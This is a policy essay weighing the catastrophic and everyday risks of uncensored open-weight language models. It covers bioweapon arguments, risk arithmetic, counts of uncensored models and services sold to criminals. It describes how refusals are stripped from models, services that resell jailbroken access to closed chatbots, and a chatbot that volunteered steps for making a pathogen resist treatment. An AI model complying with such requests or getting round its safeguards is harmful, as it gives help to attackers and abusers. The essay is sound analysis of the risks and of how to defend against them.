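Much of the case for expecting little danger dates from when models mainly answered questions. The spread of agents weakens the phishing argument in particular. A model that writes one email can't see the malicious attachment, but an agent told to research a victim, write the email, build a fake login page and use the stolen password has enough evidence to recognise a crime, so its refusal could stop the whole campaign. An attacker could get around this by dividing the job among several agents, but that takes planning and skill that a novice may lack.

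In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor urged testers to look for models that could automate a complete attack, so that defenders would have early warning. In their essay with Lazar, they also accepted that alignment would matter more as systems gained autonomy.

Their fullest recent answer is *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers make it an abnormal technology. They say their confidence about misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. It never depended on how slowly businesses adopt AI, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change.

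Narayanan and Kapoor point to fuzzers, programs that bombard software with unusual inputs to expose its flaws. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them, yet they became a standard defensive tool. Defenders also have better access to the systems they are testing. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier changes of this kind were painful, and recall 15-year-olds who brought down leading shopping sites and search engines. They expect AI-assisted attacks to put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk. Restricting access to advanced models might help for a while, they say, but open-weight models are only months behind.

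Others who favour open-weight models have also become more worried about hacking. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes about such models, still objects to what he sees as scaremongering. He thinks the best open-weight models remain less reliable as agents than their benchmark scores suggest. But he finds fears of an open-weight equivalent of Mythos, Anthropic's model with advanced hacking abilities, harder to dismiss than earlier fears about biology, which he considers more hypothetical. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) interprets a joint warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as an admission that governments can no longer keep such abilities from malicious users.

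By 2026, some of this argument had moved from whether there is a danger to how to respond to it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, largely accepts that widely available models could eventually help someone kill thousands or even millions of people. She still opposes strict limits on who can have them, because she thinks the limits would fail and would damage freedom. She prefers to build up society's defences.

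Resilience reduces the danger only if someone funds it. Narayanan and Kapoor call the US government's record on this underwhelming, and existing industry programmes to help defenders important but insufficient. A large software company can use the newest models to find and repair flaws in its software before criminals find them, but a small hospital with old equipment and no security staff often cannot, even if the same models are free to download.

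## The case that capable unrestricted models could cause a catastrophe

People who expect a catastrophe from uncensored models rarely have the small ones on home laptops in mind. They worry about a model that matches an expert in a dangerous field, usually biology, and answers anyone who asks. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Language models are reaching expert ability in a field where experts could kill a great many people.
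2. Some people want to cause mass harm but lack the skill.
3. An uncensored copy of a capable model would supply much of that skill.
4. Nobody can watch what people do with a downloaded copy, and nobody can recall it.
5. Therefore the rare attempts at mass killing would succeed more often.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, made a widely discussed version of this argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay posted on his personal blog in January 2026. He had been warning about AI and biological weapons for years (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but readers can check each premise without trusting him.

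### Motive and ability

Amodei argues that killing on a large scale takes both motive and ability, and that few people have both. Somebody who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose. A "disturbed loner" may want to kill strangers and may be able to carry out a school shooting, but he lacks the skill to release a plague. Amodei fears that a capable model would give the loner that skill, even though he has none of the biologist's reasons for restraint.

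There are exceptions, such as Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and the biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins, who seems to have carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001. Many terrorists are also fairly well educated, which looks like evidence against Amodei. He replies that only skilled people succeed at attacks that take skill, however many unskilled people would have liked to try. This is sound, but it also means we can't use records of past attacks to estimate how many unskilled people would like to try. Amodei expects a substantial number, as with school shootings. But a school shooting needs a familiar weapon and little preparation, whereas he thinks a biological attack would take weeks or months even with a model's help.

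He raises a similar objection to his own view and calls it the best one. Most people who commit mass murder alone are disturbed and may not have the patience for a long technical project. A disease might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at chosen victims and doesn't suit military fantasies. Mass murderers also tend to copy each other's methods, so biological attacks may never catch on. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the researcher David Manheim says people should first ask why there is so little terrorism. His own answer is that most people don't want to commit it.

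Amodei considers all this flimsy protection. A disturbed person's motives can change for no reason, and ideological terrorists, such as the 9/11 hijackers, do spend long periods preparing. He thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as it becomes widely possible, but that the risk is serious when added up over millions of people and several years.

Some people presumably want to cause a catastrophe, since the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s. No one knows how many would try in a given year.

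### Esvelt's forecasts

Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was worried about access to pandemic agents before ChatGPT existed. In testimony to the US House of Representatives, Esvelt (2021) said that nobody was known to have a credible pandemic-class weapon, but estimated that thousands of people were likely to have access to one in the near future. He thought governments could delay or prevent this. His main concern was research that tries to predict which natural viruses could start a pandemic, because attackers could use a successful prediction to choose a virus. A year later, in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, he estimated that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would be able to get the information needed to start a pandemic alone.

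He and Amodei worry more about pandemics than other weapons because an infectious disease spreads by itself. Someone who starts an outbreak doesn't have to reach every victim, as a bomber does, so one person or a small group could kill a very large number of people.

Esvelt's figures are forecasts about skilled people who lack information, while Amodei worries mostly about people who lack skill. A model could help either group, by finding and explaining information for a trained biologist or by coaching a novice. But Esvelt did not assume any help from chatbots. If he was right, part of the danger would exist even if nobody released an uncensored model, and only the rest can be attributed to such models.

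### What a copy without safeguards would add

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, finds that models now match or exceed experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. In one study, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology experiments. This weakens the argument that attackers lack the necessary tacit knowledge, because troubleshooting draws on it. But answering questions about an experiment is easier than doing one, and the report describes uncertainty about how much the difficulty of getting materials and equipment still limits attackers.

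Some biosecurity experts who test chatbots for AI companies are alarmed. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said that one chatbot described how to make a known pathogen resist treatment and volunteered further steps. "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it," he said, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers reflect public information and don't enable real-world harm. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist also at Stanford, considers the net effect of current chatbots on biological risk fairly small, though he thinks specialised biology models could change that, according to Enikos' *New York Times*, a Greek report on that newspaper's coverage.

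An expert like Relman can recognise a good answer and ask the right follow-up, so his experience is only indirect evidence about novices. It also complicates the case against uncensored models, because removing refusals would seem to add little if mainstream chatbots already give such answers.

Amodei replies that the danger is prolonged help rather than a single answer. He compares it to technical support, in which a patient adviser helps a customer correct one mistake after another. He accepts that people can get around any model's refusals, so Anthropic also filters out answers related to biological weapons, which accounts for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. An attacker who relied on Claude would have to get past the refusals and the filter repeatedly for weeks or months without losing the account, while one with an uncensored copy of an equally good model would face none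 of these obstacles.

This is a good answer to the argument that attackers can disguise their questions as ordinary laboratory work. They can, but they have to keep up the disguise, and a novice may not know which questions look innocent. Amodei still assumes that the model's advice is good enough to get a novice through the work. In January 2026 he thought models without safeguards were probably close to being able to guide someone with a science or engineering degree, but no training in biology, through the whole process. He based this partly on Anthropic's measurements, but other studies have found smaller effects or none.

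### Nobody watching

*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic made public in September 2026. In each, users hid which country they were in and tried to get Claude to help them enhance a pathogen or toxin. Anthropic blocked them. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) stresses that no law required the company to do so. If the same people had used a downloaded model, no AI company would have seen the requests.

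However, Gounder describes the users in these cases as scientists, and Enikos reports that the requests seem to have come from state laboratories. The cases are therefore better evidence that skilled people want a model's help with dangerous biology than that unskilled people or disturbed loners do. A government laboratory might also find another way to do the work, so the block may only have slowed the work down.

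Developers can also repair a closed model after its release. Companies had "patched" closed models many times to stop them disclosing dangerous material that testers had found, according to 2025 slides on the California State Assembly website that draw on Esvelt's work. The slides also state that nobody can patch open-weight models in the same way, though these were less capable at the time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, deleting a model from a hosting site makes it harder for casual users to get, but determined ones can find or keep another copy. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in an open-weight model a month after release can therefore do very little about it.

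### A claim about capable models only

These arguments do not apply to a model that is bad at biology and every other dangerous field, and Amodei accepts that. The July 2026 release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model nearly as capable as the leading American ones, led Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies to sign a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign, and some people accused it of trying to protect its closed-model business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

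Amodei responded in a post published by Anthropic, calling open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" because they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers. He argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would not stop terrorists, who are unlikely to operate as legitimate American companies. He wants mandatory tests for biological, cyber and alignment risks before anyone releases a sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with less capable models exempt. He wants to use the results to judge whether open-weight models are more dangerous, though he doubts the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He ranks misuse as his second concern, after authoritarian governments building more powerful models than America's.

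The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes a similar position. It lists benefits of open weights, such as adapting models to minority languages and keeping sensitive data on the user's own machine. It acknowledges that these benefits may outweigh the added risk when a model is not capable enough to be dangerous.

The argument doesn't predict a disaster from a model like Hartford's Dolphin, so the absence of one isn't evidence against it. But a conditional argument can become impossible to refute if its supporters respond to every harmless release by saying that the next model will be the dangerous one. They can avoid this by stating in advance which test results would count as dangerous and which as safe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly calls for studies of how much a model helps would-be attackers, paired with practical thresholds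 for unacceptable risk.

Anthropic strengthened its safeguards against biological misuse in mid-2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. If the best open-weight models are less than a year behind, people could download models of similar general ability by about mid-2026. Those models may still be worse at biology, because developers can leave dangerous biology out of the training data. Estimates of the gap might not show this, since they average many kinds of tests, so the models would have to be tested on biology directly.

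### How much a small change in probability matters

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on the size of a model's contribution. Suppose that someone attempts a pandemic attack once a year, that a successful attack kills a million people, and that without uncensored models an attempt has a 0.01% chance of success. The expected toll is the average number of deaths a year over a very long period:

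attempts per year × chance of success × deaths per success = 1 × 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100

If uncensored models raise the chance of success to 0.1%, the expected toll rises to 1,000 deaths a year, 900 more than without them. If they raise it only to 0.011%, they add 10 expected deaths a year.

| Chance of success with an uncensored model | Expected deaths added per year |
|---|---|
| 0.011% | 10 |
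| 0.02% (doubled) | 100 |
| 0.03% (tripled) | 200 |
| 0.1% (ten times as high) | 900 |

The table includes the middle rows because Amodei reported that by mid-2025 models may have been "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success". He was referring to several relevant areas, not a whole attack, so these rows may be too high or too low. Doubling the chance of success at one necessary step doubles the overall chance, but doubling it at each of three steps raises the overall chance eightfold, in which case the models add 700 deaths a year.

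Helpful models may also increase the number of attempts. If three people a year try instead of one, and each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, the expected toll is 3,000 deaths a year, which is 2,900 more than without the models.

With one attempt a year and a 0.1% chance that it succeeds and kills a million people, the average would be 1,000 deaths a year, but about 999 years out of 1,000 would have no deaths and the other would have a million.

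### Why quiet years prove little

Nobody is known to have used an uncensored model to start a pandemic, but a few years without an attack are only weak evidence that the danger is imaginary. If the yearly probability of an attack is one in a thousand, the chance of five years without one is 0.999^5, or about 99.5%. If the yearly probability is one in ten thousand, the chance is about 99.95%. Because these chances are so close, someone who began by thinking the two yearly probabilities equally likely should, after five years without an attack, give the higher one a probability of 49.9% instead of 50%. It would take about 3,000 years without an attack to rule out a yearly risk of one in a thousand with 95% confidence.

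Years without an attack count against more extreme predictions. If the probability of an attack were 50% a year, five years in a row without one would happen only about 3% of the time, so anyone who predicted that rate should already have lowered their estimate. But the record for highly capable open-weight models is much shorter than five years.

For the same reason, a company can't learn much about catastrophic risk from ordinary business. It may deal with offensive answers and angry customers every week, yet go decades without seeing any sign of a danger that kills a million people once in a thousand years. Failed attempts, arrests and laboratory experiments are more informative than years without an attack, because they are evidence of how many people try to carry one out and how much a model helps them.

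### The inputs are guesses

A fair objection is that nobody knows any of the three numbers. Changing the attempts to one every ten years and the deaths to 10,000 cuts the added toll from 900 a year to less than one, and more pessimistic numbers would raise it just as easily.

Asking experts doesn't solve this problem. Alsumaria's *الخبراء في حيرة بسبب مرض مميت يصممه الذكاء الاصطناعي* describes a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland in which 272 researchers estimated a 12% chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI-enabled weapons and other means of mass harm by 2030, even with efforts to reduce the risk. Spread evenly from mid-2026 to the end of 2030, that is nearly 3% a year, almost 30 times the higher figure in the invented example. But the category is much wider than uncensored models and biology, and $100 billion in damage would count as a catastrophe even if nobody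 died. The estimates are also informed opinions about something that has never happened, and nobody can check whether the researchers are well calibrated.

The calculation is still useful for deciding what to investigate. The difference between 900 deaths and 10 comes entirely from how much the model improves the chance of success. Experiments can measure parts of that improvement, but not how many people will want to start a pandemic next year.

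### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example of how hard biological weapons are to make. The cult had money, laboratories and trained scientists, including Seiichi Endo, who had studied virology at Kyoto University and tried to produce anthrax and Ebola. (Amodei's essay calls Endo the cult's leader, but that was Shoko Asahara.) Its biological weapons killed nobody, whereas the sarin it released in the Tokyo subway in 1995, a chemical weapon, killed 14 people and injured hundreds more. The cult's failure with biological weapons despite these resources suggests that a novice with a chatbot probably wouldn't pose much of a threat.

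How much this proves depends on why Aum failed. Amodei thinks Endo lacked both expertise and resources. A capable model could have supplied the expertise, and the cult might have made better use of it than someone working alone, because the cult already had buildings, money and staff. If Aum failed because its members were hasty or afraid to contradict their leader, better advice might have made little difference. One failure is also weak evidence about the odds, since a group with an even chance of success would fail half the time.

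Conditions have also changed since 1995. Amodei argues that materials in particular have become easier to get. Harvard's Belfer Center concludes that the need for laboratories, trained people and specialised equipment still hinders attackers, but that these barriers are weakening. It lists open models outside companies' safety systems as one factor that can weaken them further.

The Aum case is therefore strong evidence against the idea that a chatbot would turn any angry person into a bioterrorist, but much weaker evidence against the idea that a capable uncensored model could help an organised group that already has most of what it needs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says experts still disagree about whether AI mainly makes skilled attackers more efficient or lets unskilled people attempt attacks.

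### When the stakes are enormous

Even with better data, expected-harm sums can also seem to justify almost any restriction, including a ban on microbiology textbooks, at almost any probability if the imagined disaster is large enough. Amodei mentions mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things, which in the worst case might destroy all life on Earth. He says that only an AI far more capable than any in January 2026 might help someone make it, and that scientists are very uncertain about the danger. A yearly chance of one in eight million that something kills eight billion people gives an expected toll of 1,000 deaths, more than the 900 in the earlier example, yet nobody could tell a chance that small from no chance at all.

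Amodei comes close to this mistake when he writes that the motive to kill as many people as possible "only has to materialize once". That is true of any motive for any disaster, however unlikely, so it doesn't help anyone decide how much to give up to prevent one.

A yearly chance of one in a thousand is large enough to plan for. Engineers build large dams to withstand floods rarer than that. But they have long records of rainfall, and nobody has comparable records for biological terrorism. It seems reasonable to ask for evidence that a particular model raises the chance of a successful attack, such as a controlled experiment rather than just a story about how it could happen, before counting the deaths it might cause.

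The harm a restriction could do should be counted too. Some scientists told the New York Times, according to SFist, that tighter limits on AI's biological abilities could hold back new medicines, which would also lead to deaths. Amodei himself warns that an overreaction to AI-driven terrorism could lead to an autocratic surveillance state. He would rather start with laws that make companies disclose their tests, then add narrower rules as evidence of danger appears. A restriction also can't recover the copies people already have, so it would prevent fewer deaths than the models add.

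## Who makes uncensored models and what they are used for

The danger of uncensored models depends partly on who has them and what those people do with them. Researchers can count the models because most are on public websites. They know far less about the users, because someone who runs a model on a private computer sends nothing back to its developer.

### The 10a Labs census

10a Labs searched Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub for uncensored models, and software built on them, published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It looked for typical keywords in English, Chinese and Japanese, and checked everything that 15 prolific makers had published. It found 17,727 candidates on Hugging Face. The AI model GPT-5 then sorted them and rejected about 30% as irrelevant.

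The rest included the 3,471 original models and another 8,164 compressed copies, which are versions that somebody has shrunk to run on ordinary computers. At least 1,055 people or groups made the originals, and 61% of them published only one. Copying is more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the copies. (Because so many accounts hold copies, deleting an original does little to make the model unavailable.)

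Makers published about 89 originals a month until November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards. The increase followed the release of a free tool that automates the removal of refusals. The tool's developer told NPR that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable, which creates "a stifling intellectual climate". He also fears that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will stay powerful forever. His reasons, much like Hartford's, are political and have little to do with crime.

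On GitHub, 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that run on an uncensored model or recommend one. General-purpose chatbots made up 37% of them, and cybersecurity and document-processing tools made up 16% each. Hartford's Dolphin models powered 30% of the total. An AI classifier labelled 411 applications (25%) explicitly malicious and the rest ambiguous.

The 25% figure is only a rough guide. "Explicitly malicious" covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also the much looser category of content that exploits the lack of safeguards. No applications were classified as harmless, so the ambiguous group presumably includes most of the document-processing tools. Only nine applications were dedicated malware generators. The classifier ran only once, no human checked the results, and 10a Labs didn't measure the error rate.

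The number of models is more trustworthy, because a separate team reached a similar figure with a different method. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) started with models and training data known to be uncensored, then used the links between models to infer which others were uncensored. They identified 11,598 by spring 2025, of which 8,647 were compressed versions. The remaining 2,951 is fairly close to 10a Labs' 3,471, although the two teams covered different periods and used different definitions. Lin and colleagues also tested a random sample of 84 and judged all of them uncensored.

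### Downloads and actual use

Download figures make uncensored models look very popular. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a Financial Times investigation reprinted in The Irish Times, reports the developer's claim that people have downloaded models made with the automated tool 13 million times. Lin and colleagues found 25 models with more than a million downloads each, led by Mistral-7B-v0.1 with almost 20 million.

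Mistral-7B-v0.1 is an ordinary base model that never had refusals to remove, and people download it for many reasons. Ten models account for nearly half of the downloads that Lin and colleagues recorded, and most of them are general-purpose models like this one. Fewer than 8% of the 11,598 models had more than 10,000 downloads.

Download counts also don't measure the number of users. One person or automated program may download the same model many times, while someone else may download it once and offer it to thousands of people through a website. The applications that 10a Labs found averaged about seven stars on GitHub, where users star projects they like or want to find again. Most of these applications probably have few users.

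Makers' descriptions of their models give some idea of what people want. Lin and colleagues found 3,446 models advertised for adult role-play and 413 for offensive cybersecurity. Their list of ten purposes did not include chemical or biological weapons, but this is only slightly reassuring, because a would-be poisoner could use a general-purpose model and would have no reason to advertise. Muah.AI, a companion service built on an uncensored model, reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month.

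Two security companies, SentinelOne and Censys, came closer to observing what people do by spending 293 days examining open-weight models on computers that anyone could reach over the internet. *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026), a Reuters story published by Newsmax, reports that the companies could read the standing instructions operators had given about a quarter of these models. They judged that 7.5% of those instructions could enable harmful activity such as scams, harassment or theft of personal data. They also found hundreds of cases in which someone had deliberately removed a model's safeguards.

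If 7.5% of the models whose uses were visible could enable harm, they make up about 2% of all the models observed. Nobody knows what the other three quarters were for. The sample is also unusual because it contains only people who left their machines open to strangers, which would exclude careful criminals.

### Small models at home, larger ones for rent

Models of 3 to 8 billion parameters make up 41% of the 10a Labs census. They can write an erotic story or a plausible scam email, but they are unlikely to be able to guide someone through months of difficult laboratory work. The typical uncensored model is therefore probably far too weak to contribute to a catastrophe.

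Catastrophic risk depends on the most capable uncensored models, so testing the best few each month would track it better than counting them all.

The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, which until recently limited who could use the most capable uncensored models. Hosted services let people use them without buying that hardware. Abliteration, a start-up in Palo Alto, launched an uncensored version of GLM-5.3 at the end of August 2026, within weeks of the original's release by the Chinese developer Z.ai. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reports the company's claim that the change left the model's reasoning and coding abilities intact. *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘* (Wright, 2026) reports that the company added a cheaper model in October, based on one from DeepSeek.

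Abliteration's website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, advertises to security testers, content moderators, researchers and defence contractors. A company testing its own defences may legitimately need software that behaves like an attacker, and mainstream chatbots often refuse to help. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that some security firms find the service valuable for advanced testing, while others would rather adapt a model themselves.

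Abliteration can't be sure its customers are defenders. SC Media reports that the company has not yet introduced robust identity checks, and that it offers a moderation layer that lets customers set their own limits. The company also advertises that by default it keeps no record of what customers ask or what the model answers. A hosted service could watch for abuse as Anthropic does, but if it keeps no records, it has little to investigate afterwards.

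A spokesperson for Abliteration told Gizmodo that its models won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm. But Wright recounts that when TechCrunch tested the service, it complied with requests about stealing saved passwords and cultivating a dangerous pathogen. SC Media says the company is working on preventing violence. If both the Gizmodo and TechCrunch accounts are right, a company that sells models without refusals kept the refusals most likely to spare it a scandal or a prosecution, and left out one that might help prevent a much larger disaster. This supports the view that companies choose refusals that serve their interests, and suggests that those interests alone may not produce safeguards against catastrophe.

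### Tests that count answers

Financial Times reporters, working with Alice, a company that evaluates safety for AI developers, removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. A modified Google Gemma 3 answered a question about spreading a toxic gas indoors, generated code to steal credit card details and wrote stories describing child sexual abuse. Alice has something to gain from alarming potential customers, but Google didn't dispute the finding and called the removal of refusals "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

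These tests are good evidence of how easily someone can make a model willing to answer, but much weaker evidence that the answers would help an attacker. The altered Llama, for example, answered a question about the lethal dose of ricin, but that figure appears in ordinary toxicology references, and knowing it doesn't give anyone the poison or a way to deliver it.

After House members watched a demonstration of uncensored models in April 2026, Representative Andy Ogles said people could use such material to "build weapons of mass destruction", WXXI News reported. A demonstration can show what a model will write, but finding out whether the instructions work would require testing them, and nobody can responsibly do that in full for a weapon of mass destruction.

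Anthropic ran its own tests on GLM-5.3 in September 2026. According to Wright, its researchers got past the model's safeguards, and the modified version failed every test of whether it would refuse dubious requests. Anthropic, which competes with the makers of open-weight models, concluded that governments and others would probably use models like it "to cause real-world harm". This seems likely, but fraud and harassment are also real-world harm, so the prediction could come true without a catastrophe.

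Academic tests often have the same weakness. Lin and colleagues gave a sample of models 55 harmful requests and counted how often the answer contained none of 227 typical refusal phrases. Two AI models then rated how harmful each answer was, from 1 to 5.

| | Uncensored models | Models with refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Answered without refusing, all requests | 69% | 23% |
| Answered without refusing, malware requests | 89% | 30% |
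| Average harmfulness, as rated by GPT-4o | 4.2 | 1.9 |

Removing refusals clearly changed how these models behaved. But when an AI rater gives a piece of malware 5 out of 5, the score reflects what the code appears to do, and the code may not run. Open-weight models that nobody had uncensored already answered nearly a quarter of the requests (right-hand column), so the marginal risk from uncensoring depends on the difference of 46 percentage points rather than the full 69%.

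Answers classed as harmful may be of little use because they are inaccurate. *The Safety Divide*, a study by the ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested 17 open-weight models in their original form with ten prompts, each given ten times. One prompt asked for the addresses of the synagogues in an Ohio city and the nearest gun shops. The ADL classed 44% of the responses as harmful, but many contained wrong information, and nearly all the addresses from Gemma 3 were inaccurate.

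The ADL rightly argues that the models should have noticed the danger in the request, but an online map would have helped an attacker more. The scoring also relied on keywords such as "weapon" and "racist", which can appear in a response that condemns violence or prejudice. The researchers reviewed some responses by hand but acknowledge that they may have misclassified others.

### What hosting sites forbid

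In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that someone had removed their safeguards, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The site removed one model marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remained in November. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, told Stokel-Walker that such models were "certainly problematic".

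Hugging Face has rules that could apply to uncensored models. The rules, archived by ConductAtlas as *Hugging Face Content Policy*, ban sexual material involving minors and allow the site to delete content and suspend accounts. Another clause requires people to minimise the risk that anything they upload "could be used to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material". The archive's label for that clause suggests it is aimed at Australian users. If it were applied literally to everyone, it would probably rule out a large share of uncensored models.

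In practice, Lin and colleagues write, the site doesn't restrict uncensored models in advance and acts only when users report them. About 17% of the models in their study carried a notice that they weren't suitable for all audiences. An account that had published 936 of the compressed copies in the 10a Labs census has since disappeared from the site, along with its models.

GitHub judges projects mainly by their purpose. Its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy bans projects designed to produce child sexual abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or sexual images of people who haven't consented. Reviewers consider how a developer has configured and marketed the project. GitHub told the Financial Times that it allows code that people could use to develop malware, because security researchers learn from it.

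Rules about a model's purpose catch careless or boastful developers. They are less effective against a general-purpose uncensored model, because its maker can truthfully say it wasn't designed for any particular crime. Hosting sites could instead judge models by their capabilities in dangerous fields, but they would have to test thousands of uploads or trust the uploaders' descriptions.

In 2025 the model-sharing site Civitai banned image-generating models that imitate real people, because pressure from payment processors put its ability to take payments at risk. Users then organised to preserve the models by copying them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found that they were still available more than a week after that report. Commercial pressure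 therefore protected people to some extent, but only on Civitai.

### Fraud and malware

Criminals have been selling chatbots to one another for several years. A 2024 study by Lin and colleagues called these services "Malla", short for malicious applications of large language models. It examined 212 cases, in which services wrote phishing emails, built fake websites and generated code to exploit software flaws. The researchers identified eight underlying models. Some services used uncensored models, but criminals did not generally train their own.

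A more recent example is Luciferus, which a seller advertised on a hacking forum in August 2026 as an AI without "moral or ethical restrictions". Markovic (2026) describes the security company Sophos's findings in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*. Subscriptions cost $35 to $75 a month in the forum advertisement and $22 to about $47 on the service's own website. The seller claimed to have built a model with 120 billion parameters. Sophos couldn't verify this and suspected, with low confidence, that the service ran on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen.

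Sophos asked the cheapest version for a simple program that would give an attacker remote control of a computer, and received source code with an explanation in Russian. This showed that the service would answer a criminal request, but the researchers did not run the code, so they did not establish that a customer would get working malware.

People can download uncensored models for free, so any customers Luciferus has presumably lack the skill or patience to set up a model themselves. Refusals in mainstream chatbots may hinder these people, which counts against the view that refusals are useless against anyone with criminal intentions. But an advertisement doesn't show how many people subscribe, and Lin and colleagues found only 32 listings related to uncensored models on three criminal forums. Experienced users on those forums also taught newcomers to build cheap substitutes for the paid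 services.

Some services that call themselves uncensored depend on closed models. Kriminal.ai advertises to cybercriminals with a public price list and a promise of no filters. The security company ThreatDown found that the service was bypassing Grok's safeguards and reselling access to the model, according to Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*. xAI could detect this misuse and cut the seller off, but neither Alibaba nor anyone else could do that to a seller running a downloaded copy of Qwen.

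Fraud can cost victims their savings, and enough small frauds could together cost more than $1 billion. They still wouldn't be a catastrophe under California's law, which counts damage from a single incident. It is also unclear how much of the loss uncensored models cause, because criminals can get ordinary-looking emails from mainstream chatbots. To run a hacking campaign against essential systems, a gang or a state would need far more than a model that writes code on request.

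### Sexual abuse material

The evidence of serious harm is stronger for sexual images. In *A Core Demographic of People Who Love AI*, Tangermann (2026) reports that wholly or partly open models have led to a major surge in child sexual abuse material online. Lin and colleagues also found role-play services that run on uncensored text models, and some of the services' content involved the sexual abuse of children.

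The added risk is easier to see here than in biology. Someone who wants such an image needs no laboratory or accomplice, so little else prevents them from getting it once a generator will produce it. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues reached a similar judgment about fake sexual images of real people. The harm is severe and can affect a very large number of victims, but it is not mass death or the collapse of essential systems.

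Closed models can also be used to make sexual images of real people. In January 2026, users of the social network X used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to sexualize photographs of real women and, in some cases, children. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. xAI then restricted the feature, which no one could have done if users had been running a downloaded image generator.

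The affair was a public relations disaster for xAI, but it also harmed the people in the pictures, so it was more than a reputational problem.

### The Las Vegas and Palm Springs bombings

Two bombings in 2025 are the best-known cases in which an attacker in the United States consulted a chatbot. On 1 January Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Special Forces soldier, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, which left seven people with minor injuries. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and ammunition. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him information already available on the internet and warned him against illegal activity.

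On 17 May, Guy Edward Bartkus set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. According to a federal criminal complaint, he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. The complaint didn't name the program, so it is unclear whether it was a mainstream chatbot or an uncensored one. Prosecutors also accused another man of supplying him with large quantities of a chemical for the bomb.

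| | Las Vegas | Palm Springs |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | ChatGPT, a closed model trained to refuse | Not publicly named |
| Known contribution | Answers about explosives and ammunition | Research on explosives |
| Other advantages | Military training | An alleged supplier of materials |
| Deaths | The bomber | The bomber |
| Other people injured | 7 | 4 |

Neither case is known to have involved an uncensored model. The Las Vegas attack shows that a mainstream chatbot's refusals don't stop every dangerous conversation, which makes it harder to argue that an uncensored model would have changed the outcome. Both attackers also had something a chatbot couldn't supply. The casualties were far below California's threshold of 50, and the state's law doesn't include ordinary explosives in its list of weapons.

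Two cases are far too few to show that attackers don't use uncensored models, and such use can be hard to detect. A developer can't see someone planning violence with its model on a private laptop, and the pro-ISIS user who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI was discovered only because he mentioned it in a chat room. Local use is harder to hide after an attack, because police usually seize the attacker's computer and may find the model or the conversations on it. A long run of investigations that found no uncensored models would therefore be some evidence that attackers don't use them.

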